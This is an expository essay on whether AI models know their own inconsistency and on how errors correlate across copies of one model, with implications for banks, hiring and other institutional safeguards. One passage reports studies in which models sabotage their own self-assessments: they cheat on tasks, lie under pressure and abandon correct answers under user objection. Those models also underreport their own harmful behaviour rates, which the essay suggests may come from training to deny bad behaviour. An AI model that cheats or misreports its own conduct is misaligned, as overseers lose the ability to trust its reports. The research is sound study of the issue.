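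A bank that watches a model handle difficult loans well and then gives it the easy ones unchecked is assuming that success on hard cases predicts success on easy ones. That assumption is usually reasonable for an experienced clerk, but with a model the bank would have to test the easy loans too, and repeat the test when a new version arrives.

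## What models and people know about their own inconsistency

The bank could test far less if the model flagged the decisions that another wording would reverse. A good clerk does something like this when she says that a file could go either way. People usually claim that models give no such warning.

Testing this claim requires a definition of awareness that applies to both people and models. Here, a judge, whether a person or a model, is aware of its inconsistency if its stated confidence, or its prediction of its own answers, tracks how often those answers change. Awareness in this sense does not imply consciousness.

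Suppose a judge decides ten loan files. On eight of them its answer changes 2% of the time, and on the other two it changes 46% of the time, for an average of 10.8%. If the judge expects its answer to change 11% of the time on every file, it is right about the average but can't tell anyone which files need a second reader. If it expects 1% on the eight files and 10% on the other two, it badly underestimates its inconsistency but still tracks it, meaning that it picks out the right files.

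A judge that predicts which of its answers will change shows self-knowledge only if its predictions are more accurate than those of an outsider who has read the same files. If the two difficult files are difficult for everyone, the outsider could name them too.

### Forecasts about wordings and images

In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) asked models which wordings suited them. They had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each everyday request in a set, then corrected them by hand. Another model estimated the probability that each response would beat one from GPT-4. For Llama 2 70B, that probability averaged 9.4% with the worst wording of each request and 54.9% with the best.

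The researchers then showed each model two wordings of a request and asked which would let it give the better response. Over all pairs, three Llama 2 models and ChatGPT were right 49.8% to 53.0% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. When choosing between the best and worst wordings, the largest Llama reached 58.9% and the others stayed within about a percentage point of chance. Performance fell when the models rewrote the requests for their own use, with the largest Llama's average dropping from 29.2% to 15.7%. In a similar test by Razavi and colleagues, models judged whether they could answer a given wording and were right about half the time on TriviaQA.

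Some of the gap between the best and worst of eleven wordings may be due to chance, which no forecaster could predict. These models are also old. The closest recent test uses images, where blur or low resolution degrades the input without changing the question, as typing errors do in text. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) had 33 models predict their accuracy on different kinds of visual task and at different levels of image damage, before the models answered any test questions.

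In every condition, the other models' average loss of accuracy predicted nearly every model's loss better than the model's own forecast did. Most models overestimated their loss from blur, but 22 of 27 open models underestimated their loss when counting more objects, forecasting that they would count 21 to 50 about as accurately as one to three. On four kinds of damage, the forecasts of the strongest commercial models, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, were only two to three points less accurate than the average of other models, compared with 15 points for the open models.

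Forecasts about kinds of task were no better. When Kim and Moon compared two kinds of task, the open models' forecasts identified the harder one 52% of the time, while other models' average accuracy identified it 94% of the time. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted that it would get 86% right overall and got 87%, but it got 94% on the task where it predicted its lowest score, which was one of its best results. Like the judge that predicts it will change 11% of its answers on every file, it did not identify where it would do worst.

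Once the models began to answer, the probabilities they assigned to their answers were a better guide to their weaknesses than the forecasts. The researchers gave each model five questions of each kind, without telling it the right answers, and averaged the probability it assigned to its own answers. This average helped identify where a model was weaker than other models' results would suggest, with a correlation of 0.26. The correlation for the forecasts was 0.12, which could be due to chance. The confidence that the models stated in words after each answer carried little of this information. The models therefore compute something about their own weaknesses that they don't state.

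### The smallest change that would reverse a verdict

An applicant rejected by a bank may ask what would have changed the decision. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) asked seven models this question about their own decisions. In one task, a model predicted from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. The researchers ran the model on every combination of age and education, so they knew exactly where its prediction changed. They then asked it to edit a person's details so that the prediction would reverse, and tested the edit in a new conversation.

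The edits worked 97% of the time, mostly because they were much larger than necessary. In a similar task about house prices, OpenAI's o3 often turned a cheap house into the largest available, with the maximum number of floors, bedrooms and bathrooms. When the researchers asked for the smallest edit that would reverse the verdict, the success rate on the income task fell to 36%. Most of the failed edits were too small. A rejected loan applicant who followed advice like this would change his circumstances and still not get the loan.

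Unstable verdicts don't explain why the models failed. Across 50 wordings of the income task, Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts changed only in a narrow band of close cases, and 91% of its failed edits failed with all 50 wordings. The edits changed facts, such as age and education, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model can identify a change in spacing or punctuation that would reverse its verdict. That seems unlikely, given how poorly the models predicted the effect of changing facts.

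Models also tend to underestimate how much their answers depend on their inputs. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), two models that read text and images together were asked, in four alternative wordings, to predict how often their answers would change if the text or the image was withheld. The answers changed more often than predicted in 52 of 64 comparisons and less often in four. The predictions also depended on how the question was worded. On one dataset, removing a sentence that presented an unchanged answer as normal raised the typical prediction from 10% to 32%.

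### Stated confidence and measured consistency

An institution could ask the model how sure it is instead of using forecasts. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three ways of asking. The model gave a number from 0 to 100, chose one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea," or decided whether to answer or pass under a scoring rule that gave 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for passing. If p is the probability of being right, the expected score for answering is p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2, which is higher than the score for passing only if p is above two thirds.

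Of 15,000 numerical ratings, 13,121 were 90 or higher, yet the model passed in 27% of those cases. Someone who is at least 90% sure has no reason to pass under this rule. Correlations between the three measures ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. These may be low partly because most ratings were close to 100 and so varied little, but the labels and the decisions to pass also agreed poorly with each other.

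Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, compared stated confidence with consistency that they measured from outside. Their measure, cross-contextual consistency or C3, records how much a model's answers shift when an irrelevant sentence on the same topic precedes the question. One question asks how many more people visited Buckingham Palace on one day than on the day before, and the added sentence mentions tourists at a castle. The definition is

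C3 = 1 − D(answers to the original question, answers with added sentences)

where D is a distance between two distributions, scaled from 0 to 1. One simple distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares of each answer. Suppose that a model subtracts correctly and answers 22 in 27 of 30 runs, and adds by mistake and answers 612 in the other three. With various added sentences, it answers 22 in 18 runs and 612 in 12. The shares move from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, so D is 0.3 and C3 is 0.7. Wu and colleagues mainly used a more elaborate distance that also handles free text, and a simpler one largely preserved the results.

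They ran 16 models on six tests and checked how well each measure separated right answers from wrong ones. Each figure in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Test | Stated confidence | Agreement across repeats | Agreement across paraphrases | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
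| Arithmetic word problems (SVAMP) | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| School statistics (MMLU) | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Facts in long answers (FActScore) | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Difficult short facts (SimpleQA) | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

Stated confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. On SimpleQA, it also differed from accuracy by about 78 percentage points on average. All three measures of consistency did better on every test. Most of the gain came from repeating the question, and the added sentences improved on that by at most 0.08. In school statistics, even C3 was a weak guide because the models gave some wrong answers regardless of which sentence came first.

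Wu and colleagues didn't measure whether stated confidence tracks consistency itself, which the definition of awareness requires. Their figures make a close match unlikely. If stated confidence ranked the answers in the same order as C3, it would separate right answers from wrong ones equally well, but on the arithmetic problems it scores 0.53 and C3 scores 0.92.

A model's internal probabilities are more informative than its statements, but they may not reflect the extra errors that a damaged text causes. Yu and colleagues looked at answers to which Qwen3-14B gave a probability between 40% and 50%. The average probability was about 46% for both clean and heavily altered French texts, but accuracy was 51% on the clean texts and 34% on the altered ones.

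### Self-descriptions that fit any model

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) is the broadest study of what models know about their own behavior. It used nine evaluations, covering behaviors such as demographic bias, lying under pressure, cheating on tasks and breaking rules while using tools. It tested six small and medium-sized models, along with Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. These last three were each tested with and without reasoning, which made twelve entries in total.

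Each evaluation measures how often a model shows some behavior under several conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, the behavior is abandoning a correct answer when the user objects, and the conditions are academic subjects. The model forecasts its rate for each condition, and the score is the correlation between the forecasts and the measured rates. The table gives average scores over models and evaluations.

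| Basis of the forecast | Correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| Model asked about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Model asked about AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| Model asked about itself, given its own past rates | 0.19 |
| A different model, given the same past rates | 0.28 |
| Model asked about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
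| Model asked about AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Average of what other models predict about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Average measured behavior of other models | 0.53 |

Seeing the exact questions improved the model's predictions, but asking it about itself rather than about AI agents in general did not. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be chance. The 0.35 for other models' predictions is somewhat inflated, because an average of several forecasts is steadier than a single one. In a fairer comparison that takes each model's forecasts separately, they correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behavior and at 0.25 with that of other models.

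These figures are low even though the models had something distinctive to know about themselves. On some of the evaluations with tools, up to about 97% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model. After Blandfort and Pawar removed the part of behavior that other models' rates could predict, forecasts based on the exact questions still had a weak correlation of 0.12 with what remained. That correlation may reflect self-knowledge, or the forecasting models may have read the questions more carefully than the comparison models did.

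When a behavior was harmful at a high rate, models predicted a rate for themselves 0.15 lower than for AI agents in general, on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer in any subject. Such answers could reflect training to deny bad behavior rather than ignorance of it, and the study can't fully separate the two. The three frontier models were no better than the smaller ones at predicting their own behavior from a description of the situation, though the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small advantage.

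The sycophancy evaluation comes closest to measuring inconsistency, because it measures how often a model changes its answer when a user objects. The correlation was 0.03 when models were given a description, 0.37 when they were given the exact questions, and 0.43 when they were asked about AI agents in general. But a user's objection can be a reason to reconsider an answer, unlike an extra space in the prompt. The study tests whether models know how they behave across situations, so its results apply to formatting changes only by analogy.

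### What people know about their own judgments

People are also bad at identifying the causes of their choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their choices with general theories of what influences people, since outsiders given only a description of the situation tend to name the same causes. Blandfort and Pawar's result for models is very similar.

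People may not notice that an answer isn't theirs. In 2005, Johansson and colleagues had participants choose the more attractive of two photographed faces. They then used a card trick to hand over the other photograph and asked participants to explain their choice. Participants missed most of the switches, and many justified the choice with features of the face they had turned down. If people can overlook a reversal within seconds, a clerk is unlikely to notice that she has decided a file differently from a similar one last month.

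Human confidence is more informative than these failures suggest. In a 2012 paper, Koriat proposed that a person facing a choice draws a few considerations from memory, follows the majority, and feels more confident the more they agree. Suppose a clerk draws five considerations about each file, and each has a 90% chance of favoring approval in a clear case and a 60% chance in a close one. On average, about 90% of her considerations agree with her decision in the clear case and 70% in the close one. If she draws five new considerations at a later sitting, she reverses her decision 2% of the time in the clear case and 43% of the time in the close one. Her confidence at one sitting therefore helps predict reversals at others, even though it depends only on the considerations she drew at that sitting. As this account predicts, Koriat found that when people answered a question several times, they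 were more confident on the occasions when they gave their more frequent answer.

This kind of confidence is high when the considerations a person weighs agree, even if all of them are misleading. It doesn't reflect influences the person never considers, such as the position of the stockings.

Cash and colleagues (2025) compared people and chatbots on the same tasks, such as trivia and guessing what a sketch showed. Both groups estimated their scores before and after the tasks, and both tended to be overconfident. People usually adjusted their estimates after a poor performance, while the models often didn't. Kim and Moon's results suggest that models can make this adjustment if someone marks their answers. A model given a record of which past answers were right mostly forecast its past success rate. However, when Kim and Moon trained models to forecast their accuracy, the models learned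 how accurate they were overall but not which unfamiliar kinds of task would be hard for them.

### The case for self-knowledge in models

The best-known argument that models know something about themselves comes from *Looking Inward* (2024), by Felix Binder and colleagues. They trained models to predict properties of their own responses and compared them with other models trained on the same record of behavior. The models predicted themselves better than the others predicted them, and Binder and colleagues took this as a sign that models have privileged access to themselves.

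*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises two objections. The models needed special training before they showed strong signs of introspection, so the result may not apply to models in ordinary use. And a model may predict itself better than another model can simply because the two differ in their training data and in how they learn. Blandfort and Pawar also found a practical problem when they trained four models on records of the models' own behavior. The training changed that behavior, so a trained model's forecasts partly described the model as it was before training.

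Other researchers add a pattern of numbers that represents a concept, such as a particular object, to a model's internal computation and ask whether the model detects an injected thought. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that two open models did so at moderate rates, with no false alarms under some versions of the question. The ability seems to come mostly from the later stages of training. This is evidence that a model's reports can depend on its internal state, but it does not show that a model can tell when a comma has determined its decision on a loan application. Researchers still debate even this limited ability. One of the replies cited in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), by Lederman and Mahowald, calls the ability "content-agnostic" in its title.

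The wording of a model's answers also gives some indication of how stable they are. In *Who Flips?* (2026), models that hedged more in their first answers were more likely to change them when later given counterarguments. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that rewarding models during training for judging their own accuracy well made their expressions of uncertainty more faithful. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers, then tested them on a kind of change the training hadn't targeted, removing a hint such as a professor's supposed opinion. The trained models were better than the untrained one at predicting whether their answer would change, and they approached or matched the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts as an outsider. A model can therefore get better at predicting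 its own answers by reading the evidence well, without special access to itself.

### Whether the gap is one of kind

When a court or a bank asks its staff how sure they are and sends the doubtful cases to a second reader, it relies on people being less consistent when they are less sure. The same procedure works badly with the confidence that current models state, even if a model changes its answers no more often than a clerk does. To that extent, this difference between people and models meets the test for a difference in kind, because a remedy for human inconsistency fails when applied to models.

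But this gap between models and people may well close, since training already improves what models report, and part of the gap is only in those reports. When a model samples its answers, the probability of an answer is how often it will recur under the same wording. Koriat argues that human confidence reflects this kind of information. People also know no more than models about influences such as the order of options. The evidence fits a large difference in degree better than a permanent difference in kind. However, none of these studies gave people and models the same cases in several wordings and compared their confidence with how often they changed their answers.

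A model's failure to report its own inconsistency also matters less than a person's, because an operator can measure that inconsistency. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, found that even reasoning models struggled to describe the range of answers they might give to a question. Their descriptions became faithful when the researchers sampled a model's answers and had it summarize them. A bank can also sample a model's verdicts on a loan file by running the file through it in many wordings and counting the results. Wu and colleagues ran each question 60 times, which would not work with a clerk because she would remember what she had decided.

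## Errors shared by every copy of a model

A bank can measure how much a model's verdicts vary by submitting the same loan application in many wordings, but this doesn't show whether the verdicts are right. If the model treats any irregular income as a warning sign, it may wrongly reject a seasonal worker however his application is worded, and every other copy of the model will reject him too. Ten clerks probably wouldn't all make this mistake.

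The error correlation, ρ (rho), measures this difference. A judge receives a 1 for each case it gets wrong and a 0 for each case it gets right, and ρ is the correlation between two judges' scores over many cases. It is 1 if they err on exactly the same cases, and 0 if knowing where one errs doesn't help predict where the other does.

Two copies of a model have a ρ of 1 if they read identical text, decode greedily, and their arithmetic is the same. If they read different wordings of each case, brittleness can make their answers differ, which lowers ρ. Two different models can disagree even about identical text.

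### What extra judges are worth

Suppose that n judges assess the same cases, that each judge's error has variance σ², and that any two judges' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the summed errors contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing the sum by n to get the average error divides its variance by n²:

Var(mean) = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = (σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

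Independent judges have a ρ of 0, so the variance of their average is σ²/n. Setting σ²/m equal to the expression above gives m, the number of independent judges who would be worth as much as the n correlated ones:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This effective number comes from survey statistics, where polling ten members of one family gives less information than polling ten strangers. With a ρ of 0.1, ten judges are equivalent to 10 / 1.9 = 5.3 independent ones. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so the limit is ten independent judges at a ρ of 0.1 and two at 0.5.

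Suppose 1,000 judges each err on 10% of cases. If their errors are independent and all cases are equally hard, each case produces about 100 errors, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 9.5. If 1,000 identical copies of a model have the same error rate and read the same text, they all err on the same 10% of cases and none err on the rest. Both groups average 100 errors per case, so an auditor who checks only individual error rates can't tell them apart. But a majority vote would almost never be wrong with the independent judges, while it would be wrong on 10% of cases with the copies.

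The table covers cases between these extremes. Its last column gives the chance that a second judge repeats a first judge's error, which is p + ρ(1 − p) for an error rate of p.

| ρ | Effective number of 10 judges | Effective number of 1,000 judges | Standard deviation of errors per case, 1,000 judges | Chance that a second judge repeats an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 9.5 | 10% |
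| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 95 | 19% |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 190 | 46% |
| 0.68 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 247 | 71% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 300 | 100% |

The effective number describes the variance of the average error and doesn't predict how often a majority is right. Suppose each judge errs 40% of the time on a quarter of the cases, the hard ones, and never on the rest. Then ρ is a third, and the effective number never exceeds three, however many judges there are. Yet a majority of 1,000 judges would be right on practically every case, because about 600 of them would be right on each hard case.

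### Copies that read different wordings

Suppose that each copy reads its own wording of a case, drawn at random, and let q be the share of wordings on which the model gets that case wrong. For any one case, knowing that one copy erred doesn't help to predict whether another did. The copies' errors correlate over many cases only because q is higher for some cases than for others:

ρ = Var(q) / (p(1 − p))

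Here p, the overall error rate, is the average of q. A model with an error rate of 10% can have any ρ from 0 to 1. If it gets one case in ten wrong in every wording, ρ is 1. If it gets one case in five wrong, each in half of its wordings, ρ is 0.44. If it gets every case wrong in a tenth of its wordings, ρ is 0. A developer who makes a model less brittle without making it more accurate therefore raises ρ, because the model's errors depend less on wording and more of them are repeated for everyone.

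When copies read different versions of each question, ρ is 1 minus the brittleness score from *Brittlebench*, which is the share of the variance due to the prompt. Most open models scored about one half, which implies a ρ of about 0.5, so ten copies would be worth 1.8 judges. The commercial models scored above a quarter, which implies a ρ below 0.75, so ten copies would be worth at least 1.3 judges. Since the benchmark's changes were harsh, ordinary differences in wording would probably leave ρ closer to 1.

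Voting over many wordings reduces brittleness, so two applicants with equivalent cases get the same answer more often. But it does not remove the errors that the model makes in most wordings, and it causes every copy to make them.

### Copies that sample their answers

Copies that read identical text can also differ because each samples its tokens randomly. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this variation helps by putting small open models into a simulated prediction market. Ten agents running the same model took turns betting on which of two answers to a question was true. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, so the agents weren't forecasting real events.

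Agents of the same model that had no instructions to mislead had a ρ of 0.70, which makes ten of them equivalent to 1.4 independent agents. The correlation was similar when agents could not imitate the market price, which they normally saw before betting. Across four models run outside the market, ρ averaged 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for a Llama model to 0.83 for a Mistral model. Increasing the number of agents from 5 to 40 left the effective number between 1.4 and 1.5. The ten-agent market was right 67.6% of the time and a single agent 70.2%, a difference well within the margin of error.

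Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered ρ from 0.85 to 0.54 and barely affected accuracy. At 1.5, ρ fell to 0.21, but accuracy also fell, from about 70% to 62%. A low ρ is therefore not an advantage in itself, because additional random errors lower ρ even if the model still makes all its old ones.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave 15 open models 529 questions that call for a rough estimate of a quantity, and measured each error in powers of ten. They split each error into the model's average error on that question, which all its copies share, and the individual answer's deviation from that average. Two answers from the same model had an error correlation of 0.91, so answers from thirty copies were equivalent to 1.1 independent answers.

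Averaging thirty answers from the same model reduced error by a median of 1.7% compared with a single answer. If each model had been right on average on every question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. Raising the temperature spread the answers out more but changed the error of a ten-answer average by only about 1%. The models were small or medium-sized and ran with their reasoning modes off, so the results may not apply to the strongest current models.

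The researchers also noticed that the instructions affected the errors. Some runs used a different version of the prompt, and copies in the same run shared an error that copies in other runs didn't. This shared error accounted for up to 11% of the variance in six models. An operator usually gives every copy the same instructions, so all the copies will share any error the instructions cause, even if the applicants' letters differ.

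### Different models

A bank could look for independent opinions by using models from several companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined whether such models really differ. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same option on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly.

On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different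 designs. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

This measure shows which wrong answer two models choose when both err, whereas ρ reflects how often they err together. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) calculated ρ for models that judge which of two responses is better. On one set of comparisons, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their ρ was 0.56, so together they provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Five small open models were right only 66% of the time, but their ρ was lower, at 0.20.

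Six frontier models and the five small ones were together equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, compared with 1.4 for GPT, Claude and Grok. However, the larger group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for those three. The small models' errors were more independent but also much more frequent.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 sentence pairs, where independent errors would have produced less than one such pair. The correlation between the models' errors (ρ) was 0.39, and it rose to 0.46 when the models reasoned step by step. Errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same family than between models from different families.

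The highest figure comes from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77. Spiro equates the three models to about 1.3 independent ones, but the formula gives 1.2 for three models and approaches 1.3 only as more are added at the same correlation.

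The correlation of 0.77 is weaker evidence of a shared flaw than it appears. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so an outcome that nobody could foresee moves all the errors in the same direction. Suppose that events happen 40% of the time and two forecasters give unrelated numbers with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each forecaster's error has a variance of 0.24 from the outcome and 0.04 from the forecast. Only the outcome is common to both, so the errors have a correlation of 0.24 / 0.28 = 0.86, even though the forecasters share no flaw. All three models overestimated the probability of events, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared flaw.

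It is unclear why errors coincide. Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation between copies to preference training, which teaches a model to favor the kind of answer people preferred. In an 8-billion-parameter model, this step raised ρ from 0.56 to 0.80. When Hossain and colleagues trained three small models in a similar way, the correlation among judges built on them fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. The two results are compatible, because training can make a model more consistent with itself without making it more like other models.

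### How much agreement to expect

Some questions are harder than others, and this alone makes errors coincide. Suppose that two judges are each right 80% of the time. If their results were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so they would match on 68%. But if both are always right on the easy half of the questions and right 60% of the time on the hard half, they match on 76%, even though their errors on any given question are independent. The correlation between their errors over all questions, ρ, is then 0.25.

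In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that claims of excessive agreement depend on such choices of baseline. They reanalyzed the leaderboard data from Kim and colleagues with a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty. On the Helm data, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. On the Hugging Face data, some excess correlation remained, and the models formed clusters that roughly matched their developers and families.

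Adjusting for difficulty can also hide shared errors, because the difficulty estimates come from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, the questions that all of them missed counted as hard, and almost no excess correlation remained. After they added other companies' models, some of which answered those questions correctly, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

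One way around this is to estimate difficulty from a separate group of models. Hossain and colleagues used their small open models for this, and the average correlation between frontier models hardly changed, from 0.465 to 0.467 on one set of comparisons and from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. But on the first set, the frontier models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with the small models' errors. Difficulty for small models is evidently a poor guide to difficulty for large ones, so the adjustment could remove little of the correlation.

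Whether to subtract difficulty depends on the purpose. A researcher testing whether two models share a flaw should subtract it, but a bank deciding whether to pay for ten opinions should not, because errors on hard files don't cancel, whatever their cause. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's study, copies' answers were independent once the question was fixed, yet averaging them barely helped. Hard questions are also hard for people, so we need ρ for people on the same cases before claiming that models share errors to an unusual degree.

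### Correlated errors among people

People's errors coincide for several reasons. Doctors who learned from the same textbook may all miss a disease that it describes badly, and ten specialists who read a scan with the wrong name on it will all draw conclusions about the wrong patient. People also imitate one another. Fortuna and Bertalanič cite a 2011 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues in which people's estimates converged but did not become more accurate when they could see other people's. In their own tests of models, the spread of answers within a team had likewise fallen by 93% after three rounds of debate, but the error that the copies shared had not changed.

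The closest comparison of people and models uses language puzzles with 100 human answers each. Kohli treated the majority answer as correct and estimated that ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges. The human correlations in the table come from applying the formula for the effective number to these estimates.

| Task | ρ among nine models | ρ among people |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 0.39 | 0.08 |
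| The same task with other texts (SNLI) | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Which of two explanations fits a story? (AlphaNLI) | 0.33 | 0.16 |

The models' errors were two to five times as correlated as the people's, but the method makes people's errors look less correlated than they are. An error that most people share counts as the right answer, so it isn't counted in the human figure. With two options, no more than half the people can be wrong on any puzzle, which keeps their ρ below 0.5 however alike they think. If several models reject a mistaken majority view, they also appear to share an error. These biases don't explain the whole gap, because on the 179 sentence pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.7 judges. Kohli also drew the human answers from pooled totals, so the estimate can't reflect what particular people have in common.

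In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) used puzzles from the same collection without assuming that one answer is correct. They compared the share of 32 models choosing each answer with the share of people choosing it. The models' shares were about as far from the human shares as the shares from a random sample of two to four people would be. Here, too, people set the standard, so any systematic difference between models and people counts as the models' error.

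Spiro cites error correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, from a 2014 paper on other tasks. People who forecast the same events are also surprised by the same outcomes, so this range is comparable with the models' 0.77 only if the earlier research defined errors in the same way. There is fairly good evidence that people's errors are less correlated than those of different models, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

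The gap could also shrink if people consult the same models. Spiro looked for this on the forecasting site Metaculus, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved toward the models' predictions, but once Spiro accounted for their movement toward the actual outcomes, the models' remaining influence was indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.36). The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus users were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them.

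Influence from people to models may be stronger. Before ChatGPT, the community overestimated probabilities on largely the same topics as the models later did. The correlation was 0.87 across only five topics, but it fits the idea that models learned some of their biases from human writing. If so, a person who checks a model's work may miss the errors that the model learned from people.

An institution such as a hospital can reduce the correlation that comes from doctors imitating each other by having each one write down an opinion before hearing the others. Separating copies of a model doesn't help, because they share errors without communicating. The copies studied by Fortuna and Bertalanič gave their first answers separately, and their ρ was still 0.91. Even if ten doctors and ten copies had the same ρ, separation could reduce ρ only for the doctors. Separation would not remove errors that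 the doctors share because of their training, though, and to catch those the hospital would need someone who had trained elsewhere.

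## What shared and unforeseen errors do when one model serves millions

Most of the safeguards that institutions built against human error rely on differences between people, as a hospital does when it looks for a doctor who trained elsewhere. The table lists what each safeguard assumes and what goes wrong if every judge is a copy of one model.

| Safeguard | What it assumes | What goes wrong with copies |
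|---|---|---|
| Second opinion | A second judge may get right what the first got wrong | Copies that read the same text repeat the error |
| Appeal | A fresh look at the same file may end differently | The same text tends to produce the same verdict |
| Applying elsewhere | Other institutions judge differently | They may use the same model or a similar one |
| Averaging | Errors in opposite directions cancel | Errors that all copies share remain |
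| Spot checks | Inspectors know where to look, or errors are common enough to turn up | The trigger may be a feature nobody thinks to check |

An appeal can still work if the bank rewords the file or gives it to a person, ideally one who forms her own opinion before seeing the model's decision. Spot checks are harder to fix. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake whenever a letter contains a phrase common in one trade, and this happens in one file in 10,000. An inspector who reads 300 random files has a 3% chance of finding an example, and she would have to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance.

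Suppose a model that processes applications makes all its mistakes on people in one trade. Those people would run into the same mistake each time they applied. A thousand clerks with the same error rate would make just as many mistakes, but on unrelated applicants.

### Applying to twenty firms

Kim and colleagues simulated what happens to job applicants when firms screen them with language models. Twenty models from five companies, all from 2024 or earlier, rated how well 60 résumés fit 30 job descriptions. In one test, all the firms advertised the same job, and each interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest.

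If 20 firms each chose 25% of applicants for interviews by lottery, an applicant would have a 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, chance of getting no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got none. Five or six independent lotteries would leave out about the same share, since 0.75 to the power 5.6 is about 0.2. If all the firms used one model, they would interview the same 25% of applicants, and the other 75% would get no interviews.

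However, a lottery is a poor model of human recruiters. Twenty perfect recruiters would all choose the same 15 résumés, so 75% of applicants would get no interview, but for good reason. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some exclusion may be acceptable because some résumés don't fit the job.

Errors are better evidence of a problem than exclusion alone. The researchers rated 450 pairs of résumé and job by hand and recorded how far each model's rating deviated from theirs. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the deviations correlated at about 0.65. Like Spiro's forecasting figure, this probably overstates shared error, because both deviations are measured against the same human rating. The researchers didn't have a group of recruiters rank the résumés, so we can't tell how many applicants they would have excluded everywhere.

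### A more accurate algorithm and worse hiring

Besides causing these exclusions, a shared algorithm can leave firms with worse workers than their own recruiters would have found, even if it is more accurate than any of those recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*.

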